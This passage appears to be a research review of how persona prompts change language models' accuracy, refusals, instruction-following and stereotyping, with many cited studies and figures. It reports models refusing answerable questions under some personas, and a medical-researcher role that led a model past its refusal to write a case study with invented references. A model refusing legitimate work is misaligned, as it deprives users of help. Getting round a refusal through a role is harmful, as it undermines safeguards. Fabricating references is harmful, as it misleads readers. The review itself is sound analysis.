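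The gains are real, but they may not come from expertise. The example personas for a problem about remainders included an expert in modular arithmetic, which reveals the method to use. Another set of tasks gave the models passages that contradict well-known facts and scored them on whether they followed the passage. The example of a narrow expert for these tasks was someone who applies information from a text "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which is an instruction for solving the task with "You are an expert in" added in front. A fair test would compare the expert persona with the same hint given without a persona, such as "This problem involves modular arithmetic".

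This may also explain why selecting a role failed in the earlier study. Zheng and colleagues chose from a fixed list in which the best match for a mechanics problem might be "physicist", while an expert description written for the question can mention elastic collisions. In a more recent test of ready-made experts, *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found no gain in accuracy. They asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 open questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology, and compared no role, a generic expert, and two ways of choosing a specialist from a set of 38. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the answers without knowing which prompt had produced them.

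Average accuracy on a five-point scale was 4.05 both with no role and with a generic expert role. It was 3.99 when software chose a specialist role by similarity to the question, and 4.01 when a language model made the final choice from a shortlist. The specialist roles did make the answers seem more expert. When the language model chose the role, the score for depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. A reader who judges answers by their depth could easily conclude that the persona had made the model more accurate. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), every expert prompt lowered accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions, and the shortest lowered it least.

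The strongest recent evidence that personas improve accuracy comes from Ji and colleagues, who used personas suited to the task, such as a cardiologist for a guideline on heart failure. They also scored whether the claims in each answer were correct. With personas, correctness rose by 6 to 9 percent of the full scale in four Qwen3.5 models, 4.5 percent in GPT-5.4, 1.6 percent in Gemini 3 Flash and 0.5 percent in Llama 3.3 70B, but fell by 4.6 percent in Claude Sonnet 4.6.

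This result is more favorable to personas than the multiple-choice studies would suggest, and it comes from much newer models. But a language model judged correctness from a checklist, and it may have given credit to answers that only sounded more expert. Scores also fell for Claude while they rose for Qwen. The study makes it hard to claim that expert personas never improve accuracy, but it gives little reason to think they do so reliably.

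### Demographic personas that lowered scores

Personas that describe a social group should not help a model solve a chemistry problem, and in 2023 they often made models much less accurate. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave four models personas such as "a physically-disabled person", "a religious person" and "a Donald Trump supporter". They tested the models' knowledge and reasoning on 24 sets of questions in subjects including mathematics, law, medicine and programming.

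The study compared each persona mainly with the persona "a human", which did about as well as no persona. In the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5, the disabled and religious personas reduced accuracy by more than 35% on average. This is a relative loss, so a model that would otherwise get 60 answers right would get fewer than 39. The religious persona reduced accuracy on college chemistry by 69%. When the researchers asked the same model directly whether disability affects mathematical ability, it answered no.

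Many of the errors were refusals, which made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors and 49% of the religious persona's. In one, the model declined a physics question on the grounds that a religious person's beliefs centre on faith and morality. But accuracy gaps remained on questions the model answered under both personas being compared. On college mathematics, it did 39% worse as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter. That figure calls for caution because it stands out among 120 comparisons and the test had only 99 questions.

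The wording probably made matters worse. One of the three prompts required answers to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which encourages answers based on assumptions about what such a person can't do. Those assumptions were still stereotypes, since a disability doesn't make someone bad at history. But a prompt that specified only a way of speaking might have done much less harm. The researchers found that harm varied between their three wordings, and that instructions not to refuse or stereotype had little effect. Adding a relevant profession, such as "a physically disabled lawyer" for legal questions, narrowed the gap considerably.

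Even in 2023, the size of the problem depended on the model. GPT-4 Turbo differed significantly from its "human" score under five of the twelve personas tested, and the differences were small overall. But the November version of ChatGPT-3.5 had larger losses than the June version, so newer releases did not always reduce the problem.

### Tests on newer models

Later studies have repeated parts of this work on fewer subjects. Yin and Huang (2025), in *DIF*, gave eight open-weight models 1,000 multiple-choice arithmetic problems and changed only the demographic term in the prompt. They also replaced the term with random character strings, a kind of control that the tests with names and colours lacked. In four of the models, terms for real groups changed accuracy significantly more than the random strings did.

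A statistically significant effect could still be tiny. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the four models, got 597 answers right at baseline and between 584 and 599 with personas from the different groups. With the physically disabled persona, it matched the baseline. Llama 3.1 8B scored above its baseline with 17 of the 21 groups, so the personas did not mainly reduce its ability.

Llama 3.2 3B was the exception, falling from 302 correct answers at baseline to 165 with the disabled persona. Guessing among four options would get about 250 right, so the baseline was barely better than guessing. If the persona had only made the model worse at arithmetic, its score would have drifted towards 250. A score well below 250 suggests that the model often refused or gave no usable answer, much as ChatGPT-3.5 had done two years earlier.

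Larger commercial models have done better on harder questions. *From Single to Societal* (Li, Liu and Feng, 2025) used the same instruction to mirror a persona's knowledge and abilities, and tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level problems in biology, physics and chemistry. The best and worst gender personas differed by 5.0 points in GPT-4o, 2.2 in Gemini and 4.4 in DeepSeek. For race, the gaps were 3.3, 4.2 and 5.7 points. With roughly 450 questions, chance could account for much of these differences. Scores with a persona were also typically close to the no-persona baseline, differing by 0.8 to 4.3 points, with one exception. DeepSeek's gender personas differed from its baseline by 18.0 points on average, though they differed from each other by at most 4.4 and its race personas were close to the baseline. Li and colleagues do not explain this figure,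 which could be a real effect or a misprint.

*Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) tested newer models with demographic personas on labelling hate speech, and again found only slight differences. Even the best-scoring personas stayed close to baseline accuracy in the models tested, including Qwen3-32B. But labelling hate speech is a different skill from solving chemistry problems, so this is only indirect evidence that the earlier losses in accuracy have disappeared.

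*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on programming tasks, changing the description of the user instead of the model's role. The 18 descriptions specified the developer's nationality, gender and experience. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points across them, while the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B improved with every one, by 3.4 to 5.7 points. Since even descriptions of junior developers helped GPT-OSS, the most likely cause is something all 18 share, such as the extra sentence about a developer, rather than nationality or gender.

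## The case that the effect depends on the task and on how the model was trained

The third position is that personas help in some studies and do harm in others because models learn different things at different stages of training. They learn most of their factual knowledge in pre-training. Later, when developers train them to follow instructions, they learn to keep to a format, adopt a tone and refuse harmful requests. A persona prompt is an instruction, so it should strengthen the habits learned in that later stage. But recalling a fact doesn't require an instruction, and adding one might interfere with recall.

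If this is right, the same persona could improve a model's business email and lower its score on a history quiz. Both effects should be larger in models trained more heavily to obey a system message.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* gives the fullest argument for this view. The paper is often called PRISM, after the system its researchers built from their findings. They tested three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters (from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families), the larger Mixtral, and two distilled reasoning models, which behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the twelve personas. Eight were experts matched to kinds of task, such as a mathematician or a professional writer. The other four were a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant assistant.

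### Recalling facts

The PRISM paper tested factual knowledge on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. Accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a minimal expert persona such as "You are a mathematician", and 66.3% with a persona description of about 150 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The paper suggests that a persona makes the model focus on following instructions, which weakens its recall of facts.

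The loss varied greatly between models. This table gives MMLU accuracy in percent. "Matched persona" means the expert persona for each subject area, where there was one.

| Model | Default prompt | Empty system message | Matched persona | Average of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | not given | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7 | 71.3 | 69.0 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 64.0 | 46.3 | 49.1 |

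The researchers attribute Llama's 22-point drop to its heavier training on system messages. But a failure of recall probably doesn't explain all of it, because Llama's accuracy on social science fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options. The persona for those questions was the helpful assistant, and with the same persona Llama still got 68.0% on a set of miscellaneous subjects.

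The scoring method is a more likely cause. The software gave the models the persona, five solved examples and a question, then compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. The models never wrote an answer. Suppose a persona makes a model inclined to begin with "The answer is C", and the next-token probabilities are 0.97 for "The", 0.012 for A and 0.009 for C. The software would record A, although the model was about to write C. The researchers chose this method to keep format from affecting the score, but it works only if the model is ready to give a bare letter.

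Other tests show how much the scoring method can matter. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one model on 1,000 MMLU questions. It got 75.80% with a plain prompt and five examples. When the software put the questions into a chat format and read the letter probabilities at the first position, it got 21.10%, almost the same as Llama's strange result. The direction of the error is hard to predict. On a test of cybersecurity knowledge in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by letter probabilities and 45.7% when it wrote its answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% by letter probabilities and 85.9% when it wrote its answers.

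In the PRISM study, even an empty system message lowered Llama's score by 4.4 points, a larger drop than a matched persona caused for Qwen or Mistral.

Qwen's smaller loss is harder to interpret. The paper's text describes losses in all four subject areas, but its full table shows them only in social science and the miscellaneous subjects, where the researchers used a helpful assistant persona instead of an expert. With the science and humanities experts, Qwen's accuracy was unchanged at 68.3% and 63.6%. Qwen's default system message already calls it a helpful assistant, so it is hard to see why a longer version would stop it from recalling facts.

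The conflict with earlier work is therefore smaller than it first appears. Zheng and colleagues, whose models wrote out their choices, also found that some roles seemed to do worse than the baseline, and the losses of one to three points in Mistral and Qwen are fairly consistent with that. Only Llama's loss stands out, and it is the one that most resembles a scoring fault.

Refusals can also lower a score, as they did with some demographic personas in 2023. A technical report from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested expert personas on 198 graduate-level science questions and 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*, the personas did not reliably improve performance, and some models given an ill-fitting role refused questions they could answer.

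*More Than Just Style* provides the best support for the idea that an extra instruction disturbs recall. Researchers prompted two small Qwen models and a small Llama model to decide either by objective logic or by empathy and personal values. On ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, accuracy fell in all six combinations of model and prompt, by 0.85 to 5.65 points. The logic prompt lowered accuracy about as much as the empathy prompt, so the particular personality probably mattered less than having an extra instruction. The researchers also trained each personality into copies of the same models, which lost at most 0.55 points when tested without a prompt. However, the trained personalities were milder, which may explain part of the difference.

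Scoring is a problem in this study too. It recorded 15.5% for Qwen2.5 7B without a persona on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) recorded 84.5% for a compressed version of the same model on the same test. Scoring software that misses most of the correct answers could easily record a change of layout as a loss of ability.

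### Format, tone and refusals

The PRISM researchers tested open-ended writing with MT-Bench, which has 80 two-part requests in eight categories. Another model, Qwen3-32B, scored each answer from 1 to 10. Long expert personas raised scores for extracting information (+0.65), science (+0.60) and reasoning (+0.40), as well as for writing and role play. They lowered scores for coding (−0.65), humanities (−0.20) and mathematics (−0.10).

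In one of the researchers' examples, Qwen was asked to write an email requesting feedback on a financial report. Without a persona, it wrote a short, plain message that scored 7. With a professional writer persona, it added a subject line and a numbered list of points for the supervisor to comment on, and scored 9. In another example, Mistral was asked for the probability that two dice add up to at least 3. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36. With a mathematician persona, it counted "3 + 6 = 9 outcomes" that total less than 3, but there is only one.

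Each category had only ten requests, so most of these differences are uncertain. Qwen's coding score had a margin of ±0.58 without the persona and ±1.0 with it, so a drop of 0.65 could easily be chance. More convincingly, Llama's scores moved in the same direction as Qwen's in seven of the eight categories. But Mistral's scores fell in all eight, including writing and role play, and its average dropped from 8.74 to 7.16.

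Some of the gains may also reflect the judge's bias towards a structured format. The researchers say that the science persona adds no knowledge and instead moves answers towards that format. They found a clearer case of bias when they had Mistral grade its own answers one at a time. Its grades favoured the mathematician persona's answer in 68 of 100 comparisons, although the outside judge's mathematics score fell from 9.05 to 6.10 with that persona. They concluded that Mistral was giving higher grades to long, elaborate answers. They fixed this in their own training by showing the model both answers together, in both orders, but the outside judge still graded answers one at a time.

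The refusal results are more consistent. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the safety monitor raised refusals from 53.2% to 70.9%, or from 42 to 56 of only 79 prompts. Across three chat models and three sets of harmful requests, it raised refusals in eight of nine comparisons and left them unchanged in the other. The gains were mostly smaller on the larger sets. For example, Qwen's refusals rose by 4.8 points on one and 2.4 on another.

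However, the long safety persona includes an instruction to refuse ("firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content"), and the researchers did not test that instruction without the role. They also did not measure refusals of harmless requests, so a persona that made a model refuse everything would have scored 100%. By default, each model judged whether its own replies were refusals.

### Prompt length and placement

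According to the PRISM study, longer personas strengthen both effects. The minimal safety persona ("You are a safety monitor") added 8.9 points on JailbreakBench, half as much as the long one. On MMLU, the minimal persona lowered the score by 3.6 points and the long one by 5.3, so most of the loss came from having any persona, and less from the additional 145 or so tokens.

The personas also differed in both length and content. The long mathematician persona describes the model as checking every arithmetic operation and watching for sign errors, while the minimal one gives only a job title. A better test would add the same amount of irrelevant text, or give the long persona's advice without a role.

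In Llama, a persona helped more and did less damage in the system message than in the user message. Placement made little difference in Qwen and Mixtral.

Khan and colleagues tested where to put the role in a prompt, using 20 models and seven sets of questions. They put the role before the question, put it after, or split it around the question, and usually told the model to think step by step. Putting the role first did best on one set of algebra problems and splitting it did best on GSM8K, but no position was best overall.

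### The same request with and without a role

Ji and colleagues tested conversations closer to ordinary use than multiple-choice tests or 80 sample requests. They started with real conversations in which users had given a chatbot a role, and wrote a second version of each request without the role. Each model took part in about 2,680 conversations (1,340 pairs). Most conversations lasted five exchanges, with the largest Qwen3.5 model playing the user.

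The researchers added the same constraints to both versions, such as a word limit, a forbidden word or a fixed closing phrase. A program checked whether the model met all of them. For everything else, the largest Qwen3.5 model answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and the researchers converted its answers to scores from 1 to 5. The last three columns below show how the persona changed those scores.

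| Model | Met every constraint, without → with persona | Expert depth | Completeness | Avoiding unsupported details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% → 58.3% | +0.39 | +0.51 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.9% → 58.0% | −0.01 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.4% → 60.1% | +0.53 | +0.19 | −0.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.0% → 58.9% | +0.05 | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.5% → 55.6% | +0.96 | +0.80 | −0.03 |

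These are newer and mostly much larger models than those in the PRISM study, although there is no DeepSeek model among them.

In one pair of answers, the same role brings both gains and losses. The user asks for a brief emergency-department guideline for treating acute heart failure in adults. It must contain no commas and start with a title in double angle brackets. Without a role, the model starts with the required title, but its advice is generic, such as to monitor kidney function. With a cardiologist role, it gives more specific clinical guidance, including on poor blood flow to the organs, and its expertise score rises from 3.2 to 5.0. But it starts with an ordinary heading, so it fails the format check. It also cites a made-up reference, and its score for avoiding unsupported details falls from 5.0 to 3.4.

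The fall in following instructions is the study's most striking result because it appears in every model and does not depend on a judge's opinion. One possible reason for its size is that a single slip fails the whole request. The researchers gave 56.4% of requests one constraint, 33.1% two and 10.5% three. If a model meets each constraint independently with probability p, it passes a request with probability

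0.564p + 0.331p² + 0.105p³

For the largest Qwen model, the fall from 84.5% to 55.6% corresponds to a drop in p from about 0.90 to 0.67. The strict rule therefore enlarges the drop somewhat, but the model still breaks many more individual constraints with a persona.

Adjusting for the length of the first reply hardly changed the estimate of the persona's effect, so longer answers don't explain the drop either. The drop was largest for constraints that apply throughout an answer, such as forbidden words and length limits, and smallest for titles and section labels. For example, a user asked for a search pattern to find mentions of a "13th-month salary" in German text, with no commas in the response. Without a role, the model gave only the pattern. When given the role of an analyst, it added an introduction, a note and some examples. That response contained four commas, although the note said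 that the pattern itself had none, as requested.

Without a persona, the eight models met every constraint in 75% to 89% of requests, and with one they all fell to between 52% and 60%. It is odd that the scores with a persona are so close together, since models from five developers would not obviously share such a limit. Something in the persona prompts may be contributing. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* reports the opposite result, which is another reason to replicate the experiment with different prompts.

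The change in depth varied more between models. Depth rose by nearly a full point in all four Qwen3.5 models and did not change in Claude. Claude had about as much room to improve, since its score without a persona was 3.26, compared with 3.24 for the largest Qwen model and 3.28 for Gemini. Claude may respond to a role differently because it was trained differently, which would fit the third position.

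Much of Qwen's gain in depth came with longer answers. Across the four Qwen models, depth rose by 0.97 overall but by only 0.46 in pairs of similar length. The small increase in unsupported details disappeared when the researchers adjusted for length, which suggests that longer answers had more room for them. The persona caused the extra length, so its effect on a user is still real. But asking for a longer, more detailed answer might produce some of the same depth without a persona, and the researchers did not test this.

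The measured effect also depends on which model judges the answers. Four models scored the same 200 pairs of Qwen answers. For depth, the Qwen, Gemini and GPT judges gave the persona an advantage of 0.28 to 0.37, while Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 0.05. All four agreed that personas made answers more complete. On correctness, the Qwen and Gemini judges slightly favoured the answers with a persona, while the GPT and Claude judges slightly favoured the answers without one. The gains in correctness that the study reports for most models therefore depend on its choice of judge. The depth scores are better supported, because three people who scored 100 pairs without knowing which answers had a persona agreed closely with the Qwen judge.

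### Advice and explanations

The kind of question also seems to matter. Xiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain when climbing stairs, and for explanations, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation. Giving it a specialist role chosen by a language model raised the average quality score slightly on advice, from 4.38 to 4.40 out of 5, but lowered it on explanations, from 4.44 to 4.32.

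An advantage of this division is that it depends on the question rather than on how the model did. A plausible reason for the difference is that a specialist's caution is useful to someone with chest pain, but someone who wants to understand inflation may find the extra caveats and terminology tiresome. Specialist roles did best in medicine and psychology, while prompts without a role did best in finance, law, science and technology.

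But the gain on advice is tiny, and it depends on the choice of the six qualities that were averaged. Someone who cared only about accuracy and clarity would have done better overall with no role.

Personas can also be useful when the task calls for a particular bias. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), models predicted how difficult test questions were. Playing a weak student raised GPT-4.1's score for identifying hard questions from 0.189 to 0.575, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For most models, the same persona tended to lower the score for identifying easy questions. The persona may simply have made the models call more questions hard, which helps if they had been underestimating the difficulty. Student personas had mixed and small effects on most measures.

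### Which tasks count as alignment

The third position can predict a result only if someone can sort the tasks beforehand. The PRISM researchers call a task alignment-dependent if it relies on habits from instruction training, but they seem to have sorted the MT-Bench categories after seeing the scores. They attribute the rise in science scores to structured formatting and the fall in humanities scores to the need for memorized facts. But explaining a chemical reaction also requires facts, and an essay on ethics also needs structure. They treat science as an alignment task on MT-Bench but as a knowledge task on MMLU. They also list reasoning without examples among the abilities that personas damage, although scores in MT-Bench's reasoning category improved.

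Ji and colleagues provide a fairer test, because the PRISM study had already listed keeping to a format among the habits that personas strengthen. In the newer study, all eight models followed explicit constraints less well with personas. Personas can also reduce refusals. One model declined to write a detailed medical case study, but when given the role of a medical researcher, it wrote the whole thing, including invented references. A safety monitor persona increases refusals but a medical researcher persona may reduce them, so the effect depends on which behaviour the role suggests.

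Defenders could say that personas make models more obedient to the persona, but sometimes less obedient to other instructions. This would fit Google's warning that Gemini 3 might ignore instructions in order to stay in its role. It would also explain the commas better than the original version does. But defenders would have to give up the idea that personas improve everything instruction training taught.

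Mathematics is another difficulty, because the PRISM study counts it among the abilities that personas damage, while Khan and colleagues found some of their largest gains there. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on algebra problems rose from 67.3% to 79.9% with an expert role and no request to think step by step. That was the best of 24 combinations of role and position, so it exaggerates the gain. Their largest improvement, from 23.2% to 67.3% in Gemma 3 12B, is probably another scoring effect. The baseline was barely above the 20% expected from guessing, even though the model solved about 86% of the GSM8K problems, and the scoring software could take the first capital letter from A to E as the answer.

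The best evidence that the effect depends on the task comes from the PRISM system. To build it, the researchers had each model write its own questions, answer them with and without a persona, and compare the answers. They then trained a small add-on to reproduce the winning persona answers, and a switch that activates the add-on only for requests where a persona seems likely to help. In Qwen, the switch turned on for about 6% of MMLU questions and 73% to 78% of the harmful requests. Across 15 categories, its choices had a correlation of 0.65 with the measured effect of the personas. Most of that correlation could come from separating multiple-choice questions and harmful requests from everything else, but the switch still predicted the effect without using any benchmark scores.

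The switch also worked better than always using the matching expert. Llama's average score over the 15 categories was 67.5 out of 100 without a persona, 64.6 with the matching experts and 70.3 with PRISM.

There is less evidence for the other half of the position, that training determines how strongly a model reacts. The researchers ranked the chat models from Mistral, which has no default system prompt, to Llama, which they consider the most heavily trained on system messages. Matched personas lowered MMLU scores and raised refusals more in models later in that ranking. But the ranking is based on judgement, much of Llama's MMLU loss is doubtful, and Mistral already refused 85.5% of harmful requests, so its refusal rate had little room to rise. Mistral also had by far the largest losses on MT-Bench, although it should have been the least sensitive.

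Models from different developers differ in too many ways for such a comparison to isolate the effect of one kind of training. Zhou and colleagues used a better design, comparing small models before and after post-training, and found that the size of persona effects changed. To test the third position, researchers would need to repeat this comparison, measure recall and format-following separately, and let the models write out their answers.

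## Whether an effect measured in one model or wording holds in another

A persona that works in Llama might not work in Claude, and it might stop working when someone rewords the prompt. Zhou and colleagues tested both changes in small open-weight models. Their measurements were fine enough to distinguish a change in an effect's direction from a change in its size.

### Turning a persona effect into a number

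The researchers used 287 one-sentence personas covering 57 attributes, from age and religion to sleep quality and taste for risk. Typical personas are "You use a wheelchair for mobility" and "You accept moderate risk." The prompt then described a situation with two options, and the model had to answer A or B. Depending on the question, the model gave an opinion, made a decision (such as whether to join a neighbourhood clean-up or visit an exhibition), or judged how someone had behaved.

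Instead of counting answers, the researchers took the model's probabilities for A and B and converted them to log odds:

z = ln(P(A) / P(B))

This is zero when the two answers are equally likely and positive when A is more likely. A persona effect is the change in z when one attribute takes a different value and the rest of the prompt stays the same:

d = z(first value) − z(second value)

Each effect is therefore the difference between two personas, such as a cautious person and an adventurous one. It does not show how either differs from the no-persona baseline.

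Zhou and colleagues measured these effects in seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair is a base model and a version of it with further training. The trained models are from Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5, and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Tülu 3 starts from the Llama 3.1 base model. A gain is the multiplier that turns the base model's effect into the trained model's effect.

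As an invented example, suppose that changing a base model's persona from cautious to adventurous raises the log odds of answer A by 0.5. With a gain of 2, the effect in the trained model is 1.0. With a gain of 0.8, it is 0.4. If the cautious persona chooses A half the time, the adventurous one chooses it with probability

1/(1 + e^−1.0) ≈ 0.73 with a gain of 2

1/(1 + e^−0.4) ≈ 0.60 with a gain of 0.8

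The direction is the same, but one shift is 23 percentage points and the other only 10.

In the real models, effects mostly kept their direction through training, but their sizes changed unevenly. In OLMo 3, the first stage of further training, in which the model learns from examples of good replies, strengthened the effects for 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type but weakened the effect of gender on all three question types. The next stage trains the model on preferences between answers. A single multiplier for all attributes described the change in this stage much better than in the first. In the three series of models with separate data for each stage, the multiplier's error in the first stage was 63% to 97% of the error from assuming no change, compared with 22% to 31% in the second.

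Effect sizes also differed greatly between the trained models. The root mean square effect, a kind of average that gives large effects more weight, was 1.72 in OLMo 3 and 6.68 in Qwen2.5. An effect of 1.72 raises the probability of an answer from 50% to about 85%, and an effect of 6.68 raises it from 50% to 99.9%.

### Borrowing one model's gains for another

If training changed persona effects in much the same way everywhere, gains from one pair of models would help to predict the effects in another. Zhou and colleagues fitted gains on 181 questions and tested the predictions on 45 new ones. They scored each prediction with

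Q² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared effects)

with weights that balanced the attributes and question types. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting that personas have no effect scores 0.

The simplest method multiplies all of a model's own base effects by one shared number. It scored between 0.62 and 0.79, and more elaborate methods add little to that. Fitting a separate multiplier for every attribute and question type raised the score by 0.031 in OLMo 3 and 0.013 in Qwen2.5. The change in the other five pairs was not clearly significant.

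The researchers then applied the separate gains from each of the seven pairs to every other pair, making 42 transfers. For each transfer, they scaled all the gains by a single number to fit the new model. The resulting predictions were worse than those from the single shared multiplier in 40 transfers, significantly so in 29, and never significantly better.

An example adapted from the paper shows how this can happen. Suppose training multiplies the effect of risk tolerance by 1.1 and the effect of religion by 0.9 in one model, but by 0.9 and 1.1 in another. Using a multiplier of 1 for both attributes misses each of the second model's multipliers by 0.1. Using the first model's multipliers works best when they are scaled by 0.98, but this predicts 1.08 and 0.88, which are each off by about 0.2. The two models look almost the same because all four multipliers are close to 1, but risk tolerance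 has the larger multiplier in the first model and religion has the larger one in the second.

With a second adjustable number, the researchers could set the average gain separately from the differences between attributes. The prediction became

(u + v × borrowed gain) × base effect

where u and v suit the new model. If the borrowed differences are useless, v can be zero, and only the shared multiplier remains. This removed all the significant losses, but no transfer did significantly better than the shared multiplier, and the median improvement was 0.0003. Almost all the success of these predictions therefore came from adjusting them to the new model, and the borrowed pattern contributed very little.

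Although 40 of the 42 transfers failed, the median loss was small. With one adjustable number, it was about 0.02 on a scale where the shared multiplier scored 0.62 or more. The borrowed patterns also did better than randomly shuffled ones in 34 of the 42 transfers, so they contained some information about attributes. But the losses are unlikely to result from the particular test design, because similar numbers of transfers failed when the researchers used a chat format, reversed the order of the options, or used new questions from a separate writer.

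### How much of the effect itself carries over

Gains describe how training changes a persona effect, but most people who use personas care about the effect itself and have no base model to start from. Zhou and colleagues therefore also predicted one trained model's effects directly from another's, using a single multiplier to adjust for differences in overall strength.

The median score was 0.47, meaning that knowing how personas affect one model removes nearly half the squared error in predicting how they affect another. The score would be about zero if the effects in the two models were unrelated. With one fitted multiplier, the score is roughly the square of a correlation, so 0.47 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.69. That is a substantial relationship, but many individual personas could still affect the two models differently.

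The direct method did significantly worse than scaling the model's own base effects in 40 of 42 cases. The exception was predicting Llama 3.1's effects from those of Tülu 3, which shares its base model. This fits the suggestion that pre-training strongly influences the direction of persona effects, but one pair is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Rewording the prompt

The researchers also tested a different wording on the same model. They had originally given the model a persona and asked which option it would choose. In the new prompt, they described a respondent in the third person and asked which option that respondent would choose, so the point of view changed as well as the words.

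Using the effects measured with the original wording, unchanged, to predict those after rewording scored between 0.69 and 0.81 in five of the six trained models, but only 0.28 in Qwen3. Scaling the original effects by a single multiplier raised Qwen3's score to 0.81, which means the rewording mostly changed the strength of the effects and largely preserved their pattern. Fitting new gains for each attribute did better than reusing the original effects in all six models, and significantly better than a single multiplier in four.

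All the scores in this table allow one multiplier.

| What predicts a trained model's persona effects | Q² |
|---|---|
| The same trained model with a different wording | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Its own base model | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Another trained model with the same wording | 0.38 to 0.70 (median 0.47) |

Among these small models, switching models changed persona effects more than rewriting the prompt did. It makes sense to retest a persona after changing both the model and the prompt.

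Adding detail to a persona can change a trait's effect even more. When Zhou and colleagues put a trait into a full description of a person, its effect was only 2% to 10% as large as in a one-sentence persona in the base models, and about 9% to 13% as large in the three trained Qwen models. A developer who tests "You accept moderate risk" on its own would probably see a much smaller effect from the same sentence in a page-long character description.

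### Different ways of naming a group

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compares common ways of phrasing a demographic persona. The prompts used a direct format ("You are a Hispanic woman"), a third-person format ("Think of a Hispanic woman") or an interview format, which contains questions about gender and ethnicity with the persona's answers. Each format indicated the group in three ways, with an ordinary description, labelled categories such as "a person of gender 'female'", or a name such as "Ms. Garcia". The researchers tested all nine prompt types on two Llama 3 models, two OLMo 2 models and Gemma 3 27B, for 15 combinations of ethnicity and gender.

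In one task, the models described themselves while playing a persona. The researchers counted the words, such as "heritage" and "resilience", that were significantly more common in a group's descriptions than in those of white or male personas. A high count can be a sign of stereotyping, though some of these words are harmless.

Names and interviews gave the lowest counts in all five models and made the counts more equal across groups. Names lowered the standard deviation between groups by 3.2 to 11.4 words compared with ordinary descriptions, depending on the model. Interviews lowered it by 2.6 to 10.0 words compared with the direct format. All ten reductions were significant, so the direction of the effect was the same in every model, but for each method the largest reduction was more than 3.5 times the smallest.

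Names may reduce stereotypes partly because they convey the group less clearly, and a model is unlikely to stereotype a group it hasn't recognized. Some models took surnames common among Black Americans to be French, and one portrayed "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast from Paris.

Even the direction of an effect can depend on the model. The prompts were all in English, but the models sometimes described Hispanic personas in another language. With ordinary descriptions of the group, Gemma did so in 36.5% of replies in the direct format, 69.5% in the third person and none in the interview format. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 8.3%, 2.8% and 12.6%. Compared with the direct format, the interview format eliminated the problem in Gemma but made it slightly worse in Llama, while the third-person format made it worse in Gemma and reduced it in Llama.

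On survey questions, the choice of model mattered much more than the phrasing. Lutz and colleagues measured the distance between each persona's answers and those of the corresponding group of Americans, where 0 is a perfect match and random answers score 0.25. The best model, OLMo 2 7B, averaged 0.12 with interview prompts that stated the group explicitly and 0.14 with every other type of prompt. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma did worse than random answers on average. Llama gave one option a probability above 0.999 in 88% of cases, but groups of people are rarely so unanimous.

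### Where models agree

Older studies found more agreement between models, partly because they compared rankings, which ignore the size of an effect. Luz de Araujo and Roth looked for groups of related personas that ranked in a similar order in all seven of their models. They required an average Kendall's τ of at least 0.5, meaning that about 75% of pairs were in the same order. On popular misconceptions, the atheist persona was among the ten most accurate of 193 prompts in every model and was more accurate than every religious persona. On general knowledge, average accuracy rose with the persona's level of education.

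These regularities are real, since a persona would almost never reach the top ten in seven models by chance. But the researchers picked out the consistent rankings from a larger set, so these rankings do not show how often models agree in general. The size of the effects also varied widely, even among one company's models. Averaged over three sets of questions, the gap between the best and worst personas was more than four times as wide in GPT-3.5 as in GPT-4. GPT-4 was still sensitive to wording, however. Like Gemma, it refused more often as a "black person" than as an "african-american person", and on the attitude questionnaires it refused five times as often.

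In their later study of expert personas, Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that effects were generally consistent across nine models and most similar within a family. In every model, expert personas helped or made no difference on history questions, and they hurt or made no difference in physics and engineering. This is a loose standard for agreement, because a persona with no effect in half the models would meet it. A stricter test is whether personas with more education gave more correct answers. They often did in the largest Llama and Gemma models, but the Qwen models mostly showed no significant relationship.

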